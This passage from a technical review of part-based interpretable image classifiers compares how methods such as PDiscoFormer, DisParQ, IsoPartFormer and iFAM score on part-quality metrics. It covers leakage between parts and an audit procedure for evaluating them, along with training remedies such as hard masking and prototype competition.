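Pardyl and colleagues scored PDiscoFormer with 4, 8 and 16 parts, and DisParQ with up to 16 concepts per image from its dictionary of 1,024. The NMI and ARI in the table are computed after each learned part is relabeled with its most common annotated part.

| Measure on CUB (%) | PDiscoFormer, 4 parts | PDiscoFormer, 8 parts | PDiscoFormer, 16 parts | DisParQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
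| Keypoint error (lower is better) | 4.44 | 2.93 | 2.87 | 9.36 |
| Purity | 64.3 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| Foreground purity | 28.6 | 51.9 | 53.6 | 47.5 |
| NMI, relabelled | 55.1 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| ARI, relabelled | 27.3 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 29.6 |

With 16 parts, PDiscoFormer's keypoint error is less than a third of DisParQ's. Pardyl and colleagues attribute this to PDiscoFormer's larger input images, which are 518 pixels wide instead of 224, and to its separate background vector, which keeps its parts on the bird. DisParQ has no such vector, so some of its 16 concepts may describe sky or branches.

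The regression probably widens the gap. PDiscoFormer's few parts appear in nearly every photograph, so the linear model nearly always receives the same set of positions. Most of DisParQ's concepts are absent from any given photograph, and their positions are entered as zeros. Because different positions are missing each time, a weighted sum of them becomes unreliable, even if every concept that is present is in the right place.

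Purity scores each learned part separately, so absent concepts don't lower the score. It also uses only the ten images that activate each part most strongly. A concept from a large dictionary may be so specialised that its ten images show similar birds in similar poses, which makes a high score easier to get.

Even so, DisParQ beats PDiscoFormer on purity only when PDiscoFormer uses 16 parts. With 4 or 8 parts, PDiscoFormer is ahead by almost ten points. Going from 8 to 16 parts lowers its purity by 24 points and slightly reduces its keypoint error. One possible reason is that some of the extra parts lie between CUB's keypoints, for example halfway along the flank. Such a part would have low purity because no keypoint falls inside its window, but its position would still help the regression.

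The two kinds of purity also disagree. The 16-part PDiscoFormer scores higher than DisParQ on foreground purity, 53.6% to 47.5%, because foreground purity counts every visible keypoint in the test set. A learned part that covers many keypoints therefore has more weight than one that covers few, whereas ordinary purity gives all learned parts equal weight. Several small parts that miss every keypoint would lower ordinary purity but barely affect foreground purity.

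Tomczyk and colleagues found that PDiscoFormer had the highest distinctiveness of the networks they compared, 94.8%, but its accuracy fell by 33 points when they isolated its regions. PDiscoFormer pushes each patch towards a single part, so its parts can overlap very little. A score based only on the parts' locations cannot detect leakage.

PDiscoFormer's consistency in the same comparison was only 49.2%, possibly in part because its part maps are flat. Consistency depends on the strongest location in each map, but PDiscoFormer's training encourages maps that are about equally strong throughout the part. The strongest location may then move around within the part's region even if the region stays in place.

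### Broad comparisons and single scores

One response to such disagreements is to apply many measures to the same networks. Schlinge and colleagues built an open-source library for this, QuanProto, which has 22 measures, 13 of them new. They applied it to ProtoPNet (with and without pruning of background prototypes), ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
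| CUB | 200 bird species | annotated parts |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | manufactured objects |
| NICO, animal classes | 12,980 photographs of 10 kinds of animal | different backgrounds in training and testing |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal | several correct labels per image |

The NICO test is useful because a prototype that responds to grass may do no harm on CUB, where training and test photographs have similar backgrounds. Schlinge and colleagues divided NICO by colour so that backgrounds would differ, which should make such a prototype less reliable. On Animals with Attributes 2, the networks predict 49 visible attributes instead of the kind of animal, so a good prototype has to represent something several animals share.

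They also drew all the prototypes with the same method. The drawing method affected ProtoPNet's scores on FunnyBirds, but here it cannot explain a difference between the networks.

For the attribute task, Schlinge and colleagues replaced the usual classification loss of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool with a margin loss. If the ranking of two networks reverses between CUB and this task, the cause could be the images, the labels or the loss. A reversal between CUB and NICO has fewer possible explanations. The comparison includes no vision transformers, so its rankings may not hold for networks such as PDiscoFormer.

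*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the measures into one number, ProtoScore, which is the average of nine scores between 0 and 1. Seven correspond to Co-12 properties: correctness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness and confidence. The other two cover how well the prototypes represent the dataset and how well organised the feature space is.

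They leave out the other five properties. Evaluating context and coherence requires user studies. They consider completeness and composition to be the same for all the networks they want to compare, and controllability not applicable because users cannot normally change the prototypes.

These choices suit the networks that ProtoScore mainly addresses, in which a prototype represents a whole input, such as a complete sensor recording. A part-based image classifier would also need a test for leakage, because its prototypes are meant to represent specific regions of an image.

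An average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose one network scores 0.75 on all nine properties, and another scores 0 for correctness and 0.9 for everything else. Their averages are 0.75 and 0.80, so the network with the incorrect explanations ranks higher. Measures that vary more among the networks also have more influence on the ranking. If compactness varies from 0.1 to 0.9 and correctness only from 0.70 to 0.75, the ranking will mostly reflect compactness.

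Monke and colleagues intend the total partly for choosing which explanations to test on people, and it may save money there. For deciding whether to rely on a network, it is safer to set a minimum for each property that matters and reject any network that falls below even one.

### An audit procedure

The following steps work for a single network or for a comparison of several.

| Step | Error it prevents | How the error shows |
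|---|---|---|
| State the claim in one sentence | drawing a conclusion that no test supports | the report says "because of the beak", but the tests cover only the beak's location |
| Choose at least one measure for each part of the claim, before scoring | picking a flattering measure afterwards | the ranking reverses when someone adds another measure |
| Fix the backbone, cropping, image size and number of parts | crediting a method with an advantage of its set-up | the lead shrinks or disappears under equal conditions |
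| Select the trained model without using the test images | tuning the model to the test | scores fall on new images |
| Include a trivial baseline | mistaking an easy score for a learned ability | the baseline comes close to the network or beats it |
| Repeat the training | mistaking luck for an improvement | the order of the methods changes between runs |
| Publish randomly chosen examples | judging a network by its best parts | random parts look much worse than the published pictures |

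"The network recognised this tern by its forked tail" contains at least three claims, each needing its own test. A consistency test would check whether the learned part is also the tail in other photographs, a measure of cross-part conflation would check whether its evidence comes from the tail's own pixels, and a removal test would check whether the tail affects the decision. If only the consistency test succeeds, the sentence should become "the network usually marks the tail".

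When two measures of the same claim still disagree, it helps to score each learned part separately and look at the parts that do well on one measure and badly on the other. For the 16-part PDiscoFormer, this would show whether its least pure parts appear in different places on the bird in different images or always lie in the same place between two keypoints.

The backbone can change part quality more than the choice of method does. When Pardyl and colleagues trained DisParQ on SigLIP2, a backbone that learned to match images with text, relabelled ARI on PartImageNet fell from 62.3% to 36.4%, although accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. DisParQ's lead over the next best method trained without labels was six points. If the methods had used different backbones, a better backbone could easily have produced a lead of that size.

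A model sometimes keeps its lead when the backbones are matched. Tomczyk and colleagues report that their isolated network reaches 91.9% accuracy on CUB with a very large backbone and 90.7% with one the size of PDiscoFormer's. PDiscoFormer reached 85.1% after retraining in isolation, so the larger backbone accounts for only 1.2 points of the 6.8-point gap.

The number of parts especially affects measures that take the best match. Locality, for example, is the average overlap between each annotated part in an image and the learned concept that overlaps it most. The concept dictionary CFM has a locality of 22.9% with its 16 strongest concepts per image, below DisParQ's 36.4%. Its locality rises to 41.7% with 128 concepts per image, simply because each annotated part has more candidates to match.

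Networks change throughout training, so researchers have to choose which saved version to evaluate. PDiscoFormer's training procedure keeps the version with the highest test accuracy. This had little effect when Pardyl and colleagues retrained it on cars and dogs, since the best version came from epoch 27 of 28. But PDiscoFormer's published procedure for PartImageNet also trains on the validation images that Pardyl and colleagues used for scoring. For their own network, Tomczyk and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training images and used those, instead of the test images, to choose the epoch.

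The simplest baseline places nine fake prototypes at the centres of the cells in a 3×3 grid and keeps them there for every photograph. Noise cannot move them, so their stability is 100%. If each prototype's box is a quarter as wide as the image, the boxes do not overlap, so their distinctiveness is also 100%. High scores on these two measures are therefore not enough without supporting evidence from a third, such as consistency.

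The grid does badly on keypoint regression. Because its positions never change, the linear model can only predict each keypoint's average position, which gives an error of 15.5% on CUB. PatchSAE, a large dictionary of features learned from the backbone's patch tokens, has an error of 19.1%. Its concepts therefore do worse than predicting the average position, which would be hard to tell without the grid's result for comparison.

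Frozen features provide a more demanding baseline. Pardyl and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, to each image separately and assigned every patch to one of 16 directions. The directions differ from image to image, so direction 3 in one photograph is unrelated to direction 3 in the next. Yet this baseline has a locality of 19.3%, slightly above the 18.1% of ProtoQuant's codebook trained without labels. Its foreground purity is only 14.9%, compared with 82.1% for ProtoQuant. Locality alone would give no evidence that ProtoQuant learned anything useful about parts, but foreground purity shows that it did.

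Part-quality scores can vary more between training runs than accuracy does. Pardyl and colleagues trained a version of DisParQ that needs less compute three times. The standard deviation was 0.15 points for accuracy, 0.51 for foreground purity and 0.82 for a version of consistency based on overlap with part masks. In their main results, which come from single runs, ProtoQuant scores 0.6 points higher than DisParQ on foreground purity, a difference too small to show which method is better. Even with three runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of less than about two points would be inconclusive.

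When Pardyl and colleagues retrained a 50-part PDiscoFormer on PartImageNet with the original code, its foreground purity was 35.5%, compared with 54.9% for the released model. Accuracy differed by only 1.2 points, and mean IoU was almost the same. Mean IoU doesn't measure whether a part stays the same across images, so the retrained network probably divides each image about as well but uses its parts less consistently. The difference between the models may not be due to chance alone, but someone who tested only the retrained model would have reached a very different conclusion about PDiscoFormer from someone who tested only the released one.

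Randomly chosen pictures can show obvious failures that metrics and hand-picked pictures miss. A paper that hand-picked its examples could have shown only the steadier of ProtoPNet's two cuckoo prototypes.

Twenty randomly chosen parts are enough to reveal common problems. If a fifth of a network's parts are jumbled, the chance that a sample of 20 includes none of them is about 1%. The pictures shown for each part should come from random test images in which it contributed to the decision, not only from its strongest matches. Publishing the selection code and random seed lets others check that nobody replaced bad examples.

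## Training choices that protect part quality

Self-attention can mix information only between patches that a network processes together, so a classifier can prevent leakage by finding the parts first and then processing each one separately. The first step still needs the whole photograph, because context helps the network recognise a part.

Aniraj and colleagues do this with two vision transformers in their work on metonymy. The first takes the whole photograph as input and learns part maps on a frozen DINOv3 backbone, using most of PDiscoFormer's losses. The second uses early masking to process each part separately, and each part has its own copy of the class and register tokens.

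The network is trained to predict attributes such as "has a hooked bill" instead of species names. Each part produces a score for every attribute, and a softmax across the parts weights these scores. If the head scores 4 for a hooked bill, the wing 1 and the tail 0, the head gets about 94% of the weight and the combined score is 3.8. An error about the bill therefore mostly changes the head's map.

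### Soft masks, hard masks and the straight-through estimator

The first transformer may assign a patch 60% to the head and 40% to the neck. Aniraj and colleagues compare three ways of turning these shares into masks for the second transformer.

- **Soft masks** use the shares to weight attention. Suppose the head fully owns 20 patches and has a 1% share in 200 others. If attention is proportional to the shares, 9% of it goes to patches outside the head in every layer, and training can increase this if it helps the predictions. Leakage is smaller than with no mask, but still possible.
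- **Hard masks** give each patch wholly to its strongest part, which rules out this leakage. But the second transformer never sees what a part would gain from a patch outside its mask, so its errors can teach a part to shrink but not to grow.
- **The straight-through estimator** predicts with hard masks and learns as if the masks were soft.

The estimator computes

output = hard + (soft − copy of soft).

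The terms in brackets cancel, so the prediction depends only on the hard masks. The gradients, which determine how training adjusts the network, flow only through the soft output because the hard output and the copy count as constants. If the neck would benefit from the disputed patch, training can therefore raise the neck's share of it from 40% until the patch is assigned to the neck.

The table gives averages over three training runs. A lower part specificity suggests more leakage. The last column shows the most predictive part overlap on chest X-rays.

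| Network | CUB, adjusted Rand index (%) | CUB, part specificity | CelebA, adjusted Rand index (%) | CelebA, part specificity | CheXpert, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 50.3 | 0.035 | 49.5 | 0.017 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 42.0 | 0.046 | 69.4 | 0.167 | 0.28 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 71.0 | 0.052 | 80.3 | 0.163 | 0.56 |
| Two stages, straight-through | 73.9 | 0.056 | 97.5 | 0.167 | 0.76 |

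Isolation improves the part maps as well as the features. A network that leaks can predict leg colour from a small patch of the body, so training does little to make it locate the legs. The one-stage network's part maps often omitted the legs on birds and the hair on faces. On X-rays, every version except the straight-through one frequently concentrated on the left lung and missed the right.

The second transformer also adds many trainable weights, while the one-stage network keeps its backbone frozen. This extra capacity is unlikely to explain the gain on CUB, because the soft-mask version has the same capacity and produced worse parts than the one-stage network.

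The evidence that soft masks fail because of leakage is less clear. On CelebA, soft masks have the same part specificity as the straight-through version, so little seems to leak, yet their parts match the facial landmarks much less well. On CheXpert, they do far worse than the one-stage network, which doesn't limit leakage. Aniraj and colleagues take this X-ray result as proof that the network was exploiting leakage again. Soft masks do permit leakage, but something else, perhaps less stable training, probably contributed to the poor parts.

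The losses that shape the parts matter too. PDiscoFormer's loss pushes the parts' feature vectors towards right angles to one another, which is a poor fit for parts that look alike, such as a bird's head and wing of the same brown. The new network subtracts the average of the parts' vectors before applying the penalty, so parts can share a colour. The straight-through version scored 73.9% on CUB with the new loss and 62.3% with the old one.

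Running two transformers roughly halves the speed, from 310 to 143 images per second on one graphics card. Adding the first stage's scores restores the accuracy lost through isolation, but reintroduces evidence from leaky features. On CheXpert, the combined scores reach 88.4% on AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing gives 50%, compared with 81.0% for the isolated parts. The paper presents the 88.4% and the overlap of 0.76 together as a gain in both accuracy and faithfulness. However, the overlap applies to the isolated parts and does not show where the first stage's evidence came from.

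### Keeping the background out

A simpler use of two stages is to remove the background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) describes iFAM, a network whose first stage is a PDiscoFormer that learns from class labels. iFAM merges all the object parts that PDiscoFormer finds into one hard mask, and the second stage classifies the image from the patches inside the mask.

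They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds from CUB onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The usual score is accuracy on the hardest group of test images, such as waterbirds on land, because a network that relies on the background will fail there.

When the mask was the true outline of each bird, applying it early gave 97.2% accuracy on the hardest group, while applying it late gave only 84.0%. Both versions used a perfect mask, so the late version's errors cannot come from a badly placed outline. Information from the background had evidently entered the bird's features before the mask was applied. iFAM, which has to find the bird without being given its outline, reached 97.0%.

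A similar test uses ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes. Researchers paste each object onto a background from its own class and onto a random one, then compare accuracy. The accuracy gap was 6.0 points for an ordinary DINOv2 classifier and 2.4 points for iFAM. Some of iFAM's remaining gap may come from background patches inside the mask, or from masks that are worse on unfamiliar backgrounds.

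iFAM's second stage lets all the patches inside the mask exchange information, so evidence can still leak from the wing to the head. Someone who wants to rule out reliance on water can use this design, but it does not justify the claim that the beak decided the answer.

The mask's shape can also carry information about the species. A first stage trained only to help the second could keep the left half of the bird for gulls and the right half for terns, and the second stage could identify the species from that shape. iFAM counters this with PDiscoFormer's losses, which favour coherent parts that recur across images. These losses make such a code harder to learn but do not rule it out. The same weakness affects any network that finds its parts in the full photograph, however strictly it processes them afterwards.

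### IsoPartFormer: isolated parts and pairs

IsoPartFormer, by Tomczyk and colleagues, keeps parts isolated through to the class score. It first uses frozen DINOv2 features to separate the object from the background, then divides the object into six coarse parts that all classes share. Each coarse part contains several smaller parts, 16 in total across the object, which compete only with others in the same coarse part.

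Each coarse part then goes through every layer of the transformer alone. The network shifts the part's position codes to centre it in the grid, which removes information about where it was in the photograph. Only the last layers are trained, 4 of 40 in the main version. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the network can compute their output once per part and store it.

Some evidence depends on two parts together, such as a dark head on a pale breast. For each of the 15 possible pairs, the network joins the stored features of both parts and runs them through the last layers to produce a separate pair term. The terms for the individual parts stay the same.

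Every class has a prototype graph, with one learned vector for each part and one for each pair. Because the parts have fixed identities, the network compares the head only with the class's head vector and needs no search for the best match. With cos as the cosine similarity between a feature vector and the class's vector, the terms are

part term = s · w · (cos − 1)

pair term = s′ · (cos − 1) / number of pairs.

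Here w is the part's share of the object's area, and s and s′ are learned scales. The class score is the sum of the terms. A perfect match contributes zero, and a weaker match lowers the score. The table shows an invented bird whose head covers 40% of its area and whose body covers 60%, with s = 20 and s′ = 10.

| Term | Clay-coloured sparrow, cosine | Clay-coloured sparrow, term | Brewer's sparrow, cosine | Brewer's sparrow, term | Difference |
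|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 | 2.4 |
| Body | 0.8 | −2.4 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Head and body as a pair | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.7 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Class score | | −4.2 | | −8.6 | 4.4 |

The explanation shows differences like those in the last column, computed against the average of the three next-best classes. In the example, the body fits both species equally well, so it contributes nothing to the decision. The loss also trains each term to identify the class by itself, which discourages the network from relying on a single part.

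Tomczyk and colleagues added the components one at a time on CUB. Isolating the parts of a frozen backbone removed all cross-part conflation but slightly lowered accuracy. The pair terms then raised accuracy from 89.2% to 90.0%, and by 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs in which single parts were most ambiguous. Dividing coarse parts into smaller ones raised the adjusted Rand index from 31.5% to 51.0%. A flat division into the same number of parts reached only 35.0%, so the hierarchy helps. But these Rand indices measure the quality of the small parts, whereas the class score and the explanation use the six coarse ones.

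The guarantee of zero leakage applies only once the parts' outlines and areas are fixed. A part's weight w depends on the area of the whole object, so hiding the tail could slightly change the head's term in the exact sum if the network measured the areas again. The outlines also come from features of the full photograph.

Pair terms are also hard to interpret because the formula doesn't require them to describe a relation between their parts. In the example, the 2.0 points for the pair could come entirely from the head, and a user couldn't tell. Each part belongs to five of the 15 pairs, so if the pairs contribute much of the score, the explanation becomes closer to "this looks like the whole bird".

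### Learning parts without class labels

Training on class labels favours features that separate the classes, whether or not they form a recognisable part. In tests by Pardyl and colleagues, both PIP-Net and ProtoQuant matched the annotated parts of PartImageNet less well after the training stage that uses labels. One remedy is to freeze the backbone and learn a dictionary of recurring features before using any labels.

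ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, assigns each feature vector to the most similar entry in a codebook and moves that entry towards the vectors assigned to it. The codebook has about ten entries per class. A classifier like PIP-Net's then learns non-negative weights from codebook entries to classes, while the backbone stays frozen.

The prototypes seem unusually stable. The benchmark by Sacha and colleagues changes only pixels outside a prototype's box. With a small transformer backbone, the strongest prototype's score changed by 0.07% and accuracy fell by 0.35 points. But the location of the match changed by 20.3%, about as much as in older networks. Janusz and colleagues attribute this change in location to inaccurate methods for visualizing the match.

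Another possible reason is that ProtoQuant's scores pass through a steep softmax. If a patch leads its nearest competitor by 10 before the softmax, its share is 99.995%, and if the attack cuts that lead to 8, its share is still 99.97%. So the score can barely change even when the features change much more. The small loss of accuracy is better evidence of stability than the small change in the score.

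A frozen backbone still reflects the influence of labels if it was trained on them, as an ordinary ImageNet classifier is. DisParQ avoids this by using DINOv2, which was trained without labels.

#### How DisParQ describes an image

DisParQ, by Pardyl and colleagues, turns an image into a short description from which it tries to recover what the backbone knew about the whole image. It works in five steps:

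1. **Extract features.** The network combines features from several layers of the frozen backbone and enlarges the grid, using the photograph to sharpen the boundaries.
2. **Choose concepts.** It compares every location with 1,024 learned prototypes and keeps the 16 that are strongest on average across the image. During training, a balancing step spreads the choices over the dictionary so that a few prototypes do not dominate.
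3. **Assign locations.** The 16 chosen concepts compete again at each location, and the strongest one takes it. The regions therefore cannot overlap.
4. **Describe appearance.** One concept may cover many kinds of wheel. The network averages the features in the wheel's region, subtracts the wheel prototype and replaces the difference with the nearest combination of entries from codebooks for that concept. This code is the concept's attribute.
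5. **Decode.** A small transformer receives the concept, attribute and position at each location. It predicts the vector with which the backbone summarises the whole image.

Training rewards a close match between the predicted and actual vectors, and uses losses similar to PDiscoFormer's to keep the regions coherent. At first the attributes can take any value. After the network has learned its concepts, training freezes them and fits the codebooks and the final decoder.

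Pardyl and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the decoded vectors to measure how much information survives. It reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for the backbone's own vectors. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the figures were 55.3% and 55.4%. Accuracy fell more on fine-grained recognition, with a drop of 2.2 points on Stanford Cars. Removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points in one test, so the names and positions of the concepts are not enough on their own to preserve it.

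DisParQ's decoder mixes the concepts before the linear classifier, so the class score is not a sum over concepts. To explain a prediction, DisParQ deletes one concept at a time, decodes the rest and records how much the class score falls. This directly measures each concept's effect on the decision, but the effects need not sum to the class score.

#### What freezing leaves in place

Freezing a transformer's weights can prevent fine-tuning from adding leakage between parts, but it doesn't remove the leakage learned in pretraining. In experiments by Tomczyk and colleagues, a frozen DINOv2 with ordinary attention had a cross-part conflation of 8.2%, and fine-tuning it on class labels raised this to 20.4%.

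DisParQ's tidy regions do not solve this problem, since the code for a wheel could still contain information about the bonnet.

DisParQ's training may even encourage this leakage, since its target is a summary of the whole image and an additional loss in the first stage rewards region features that preserve information about the entire image. The high accuracy on ImageNet is evidence that the description is rich, but some of that richness may come from leakage. Researchers could check by computing each attribute from its region alone and measuring how far accuracy falls.

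### Separating duplicate parts

Prototype collapse needs a different remedy, because isolating parts does not stop a network from learning the same part several times. *OPAL* makes prototypes compete for each location by applying a softmax across all of them. On CUB, which has 200 species, five prototypes per species make 1,000 in total. If one prototype gets 90% of a location, the other 999 share the remaining 10%.

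Competition alone could lead the network to rely on one good prototype and leave the other four unused. *OPAL* therefore gives each species a fixed target in which its five prototypes are equally strong and all others are zero. The cosine similarity with this target is 0.45 if only one of the five is active and 1 if all five are equally active. Together, competition and the fixed target push the network to find five different places on the bird.

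However, they do not guarantee it. The match with the target would also be perfect if every location were divided equally among the five prototypes of the right species, but then no prototype would mark a particular place. Training seems not to produce this solution, since *OPAL*'s prototypes rarely share a location.

The fixed targets also protect accuracy. Without them, adding competition lowered accuracy on CUB from 82.3% to 73.7%. The full network reached 85.6%, slightly above the 84.2% of the same backbone without prototypes. However, species cannot share prototypes, so the prototypes of two sparrow species with nearly identical wings must compete for the same patch. Huang and colleagues suspect this conflict in ProtoPNet. *OPAL* also works only with convolutional backbones so far.

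Jia and colleagues require each class's prototypes to be at right angles to one another, which rules out exact copies but does not determine their directions. Suppose a patch has the features (3, 4) and the class score adds up the squared match with each prototype. Prototypes along the two axes contribute 9 and 16. If both turn by 45 degrees, they contribute 24.5 and 0.5. The total is still 25, but the explanation now attributes almost all of it to one prototype instead of dividing it between two.

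Something else in training must therefore favour one set of directions. Jia and colleagues penalise similarity maps that overlap and maps that spread over the image. Consistency on CUB fell from 76.8% to 74.6% without the overlap penalty and to 73.2% without the spreading penalty. Their network also learns a weight for each prototype, which is exactly zero for unhelpful prototypes. Most CUB photographs have three active prototypes, which leaves fewer opportunities for duplicates.

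### Supervising and correcting parts

If a learned part matches the beak in some images and the foot in others, the model may need training information that class labels do not provide. Part masks are the most direct solution, but drawing them is slow. Attribute labels are a substitute that is quicker to provide. The label "hooked bill", for example, implies that a bill exists and matters, but does not give its location.

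The two-stage experiments suggest that training on attributes is not enough by itself. On the same annotations, PDiscoFormer, trained on species, had an adjusted Rand index of 47.8%, and the one-stage network trained on attributes had 50.3%. The large gain came when Aniraj and colleagues added isolation.

That gain also depends on how they scored the parts. They merged CUB's 15 keypoints into seven regions that match the attribute groups. The head region alone contains seven keypoints, so a network scores lower if it separates the beak from the crown. On NMI, the lead over PDiscoFormer was only 1.5 points. The result shows that attributes can steer a network towards chosen parts, but it is weaker evidence that those parts are better for other purposes.

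Users can also correct parts after training. Someone who notices in a few images that one of iFAM's parts always marks a chest tube can exclude that part from every image, so the second stage no longer receives those pixels. iFAM can also discard individual patches that fit their part poorly. For example, if 95% of the wing patches in training lie within a certain distance of the wing's prototype, the network can treat any patch farther away as background, though this may remove patches that show an unusual wing.

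Aniraj and colleagues suggest automating the choice of parts to exclude. The procedure removes each part in turn and drops it permanently if accuracy improves on a validation set. This requires validation images without the misleading pattern. If waterbirds appear on water in the validation images too, removing a part that marks water will lower accuracy, so the procedure will keep that part.

ProtoQuant lets users switch off entries in the codebook without retraining. Switching off a "water" prototype removes its term from the score, but information about the water may have leaked into the features of the bird's wing, where it could still affect the prediction. If a prototype responds to both beaks and feet, users can't switch off one without the other.

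| Fault | Remedy | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence leaks between parts | find the parts, then process each alone with hard masks | about half the speed in one test; often some accuracy | the outlines still depend on the whole image |
| Isolated parts miss evidence that needs two parts | separate pair terms, as in IsoPartFormer | up to 15 more terms to read | a pair's credit may come from only one of its parts |
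| Background influences the answer | one hard mask around the object, as in iFAM | a second transformer | parts of the object still leak into one another |
| Class labels distort the parts | a dictionary on a frozen, self-supervised backbone | up to 2.2 points of accuracy for DisParQ | the frozen features already leak |
| Several prototypes mark the same place | competition at each location; prototypes at right angles | no sharing of prototypes between classes | different places can still share the same leaked evidence |
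| A part drifts between body parts | train on attributes or part masks | people have to label them | the parts may suit only the chosen labels |
| A part marks something irrelevant | let users switch it off | inspection, or validation images without the same bias | leaked traces remain unless the pixels go too |
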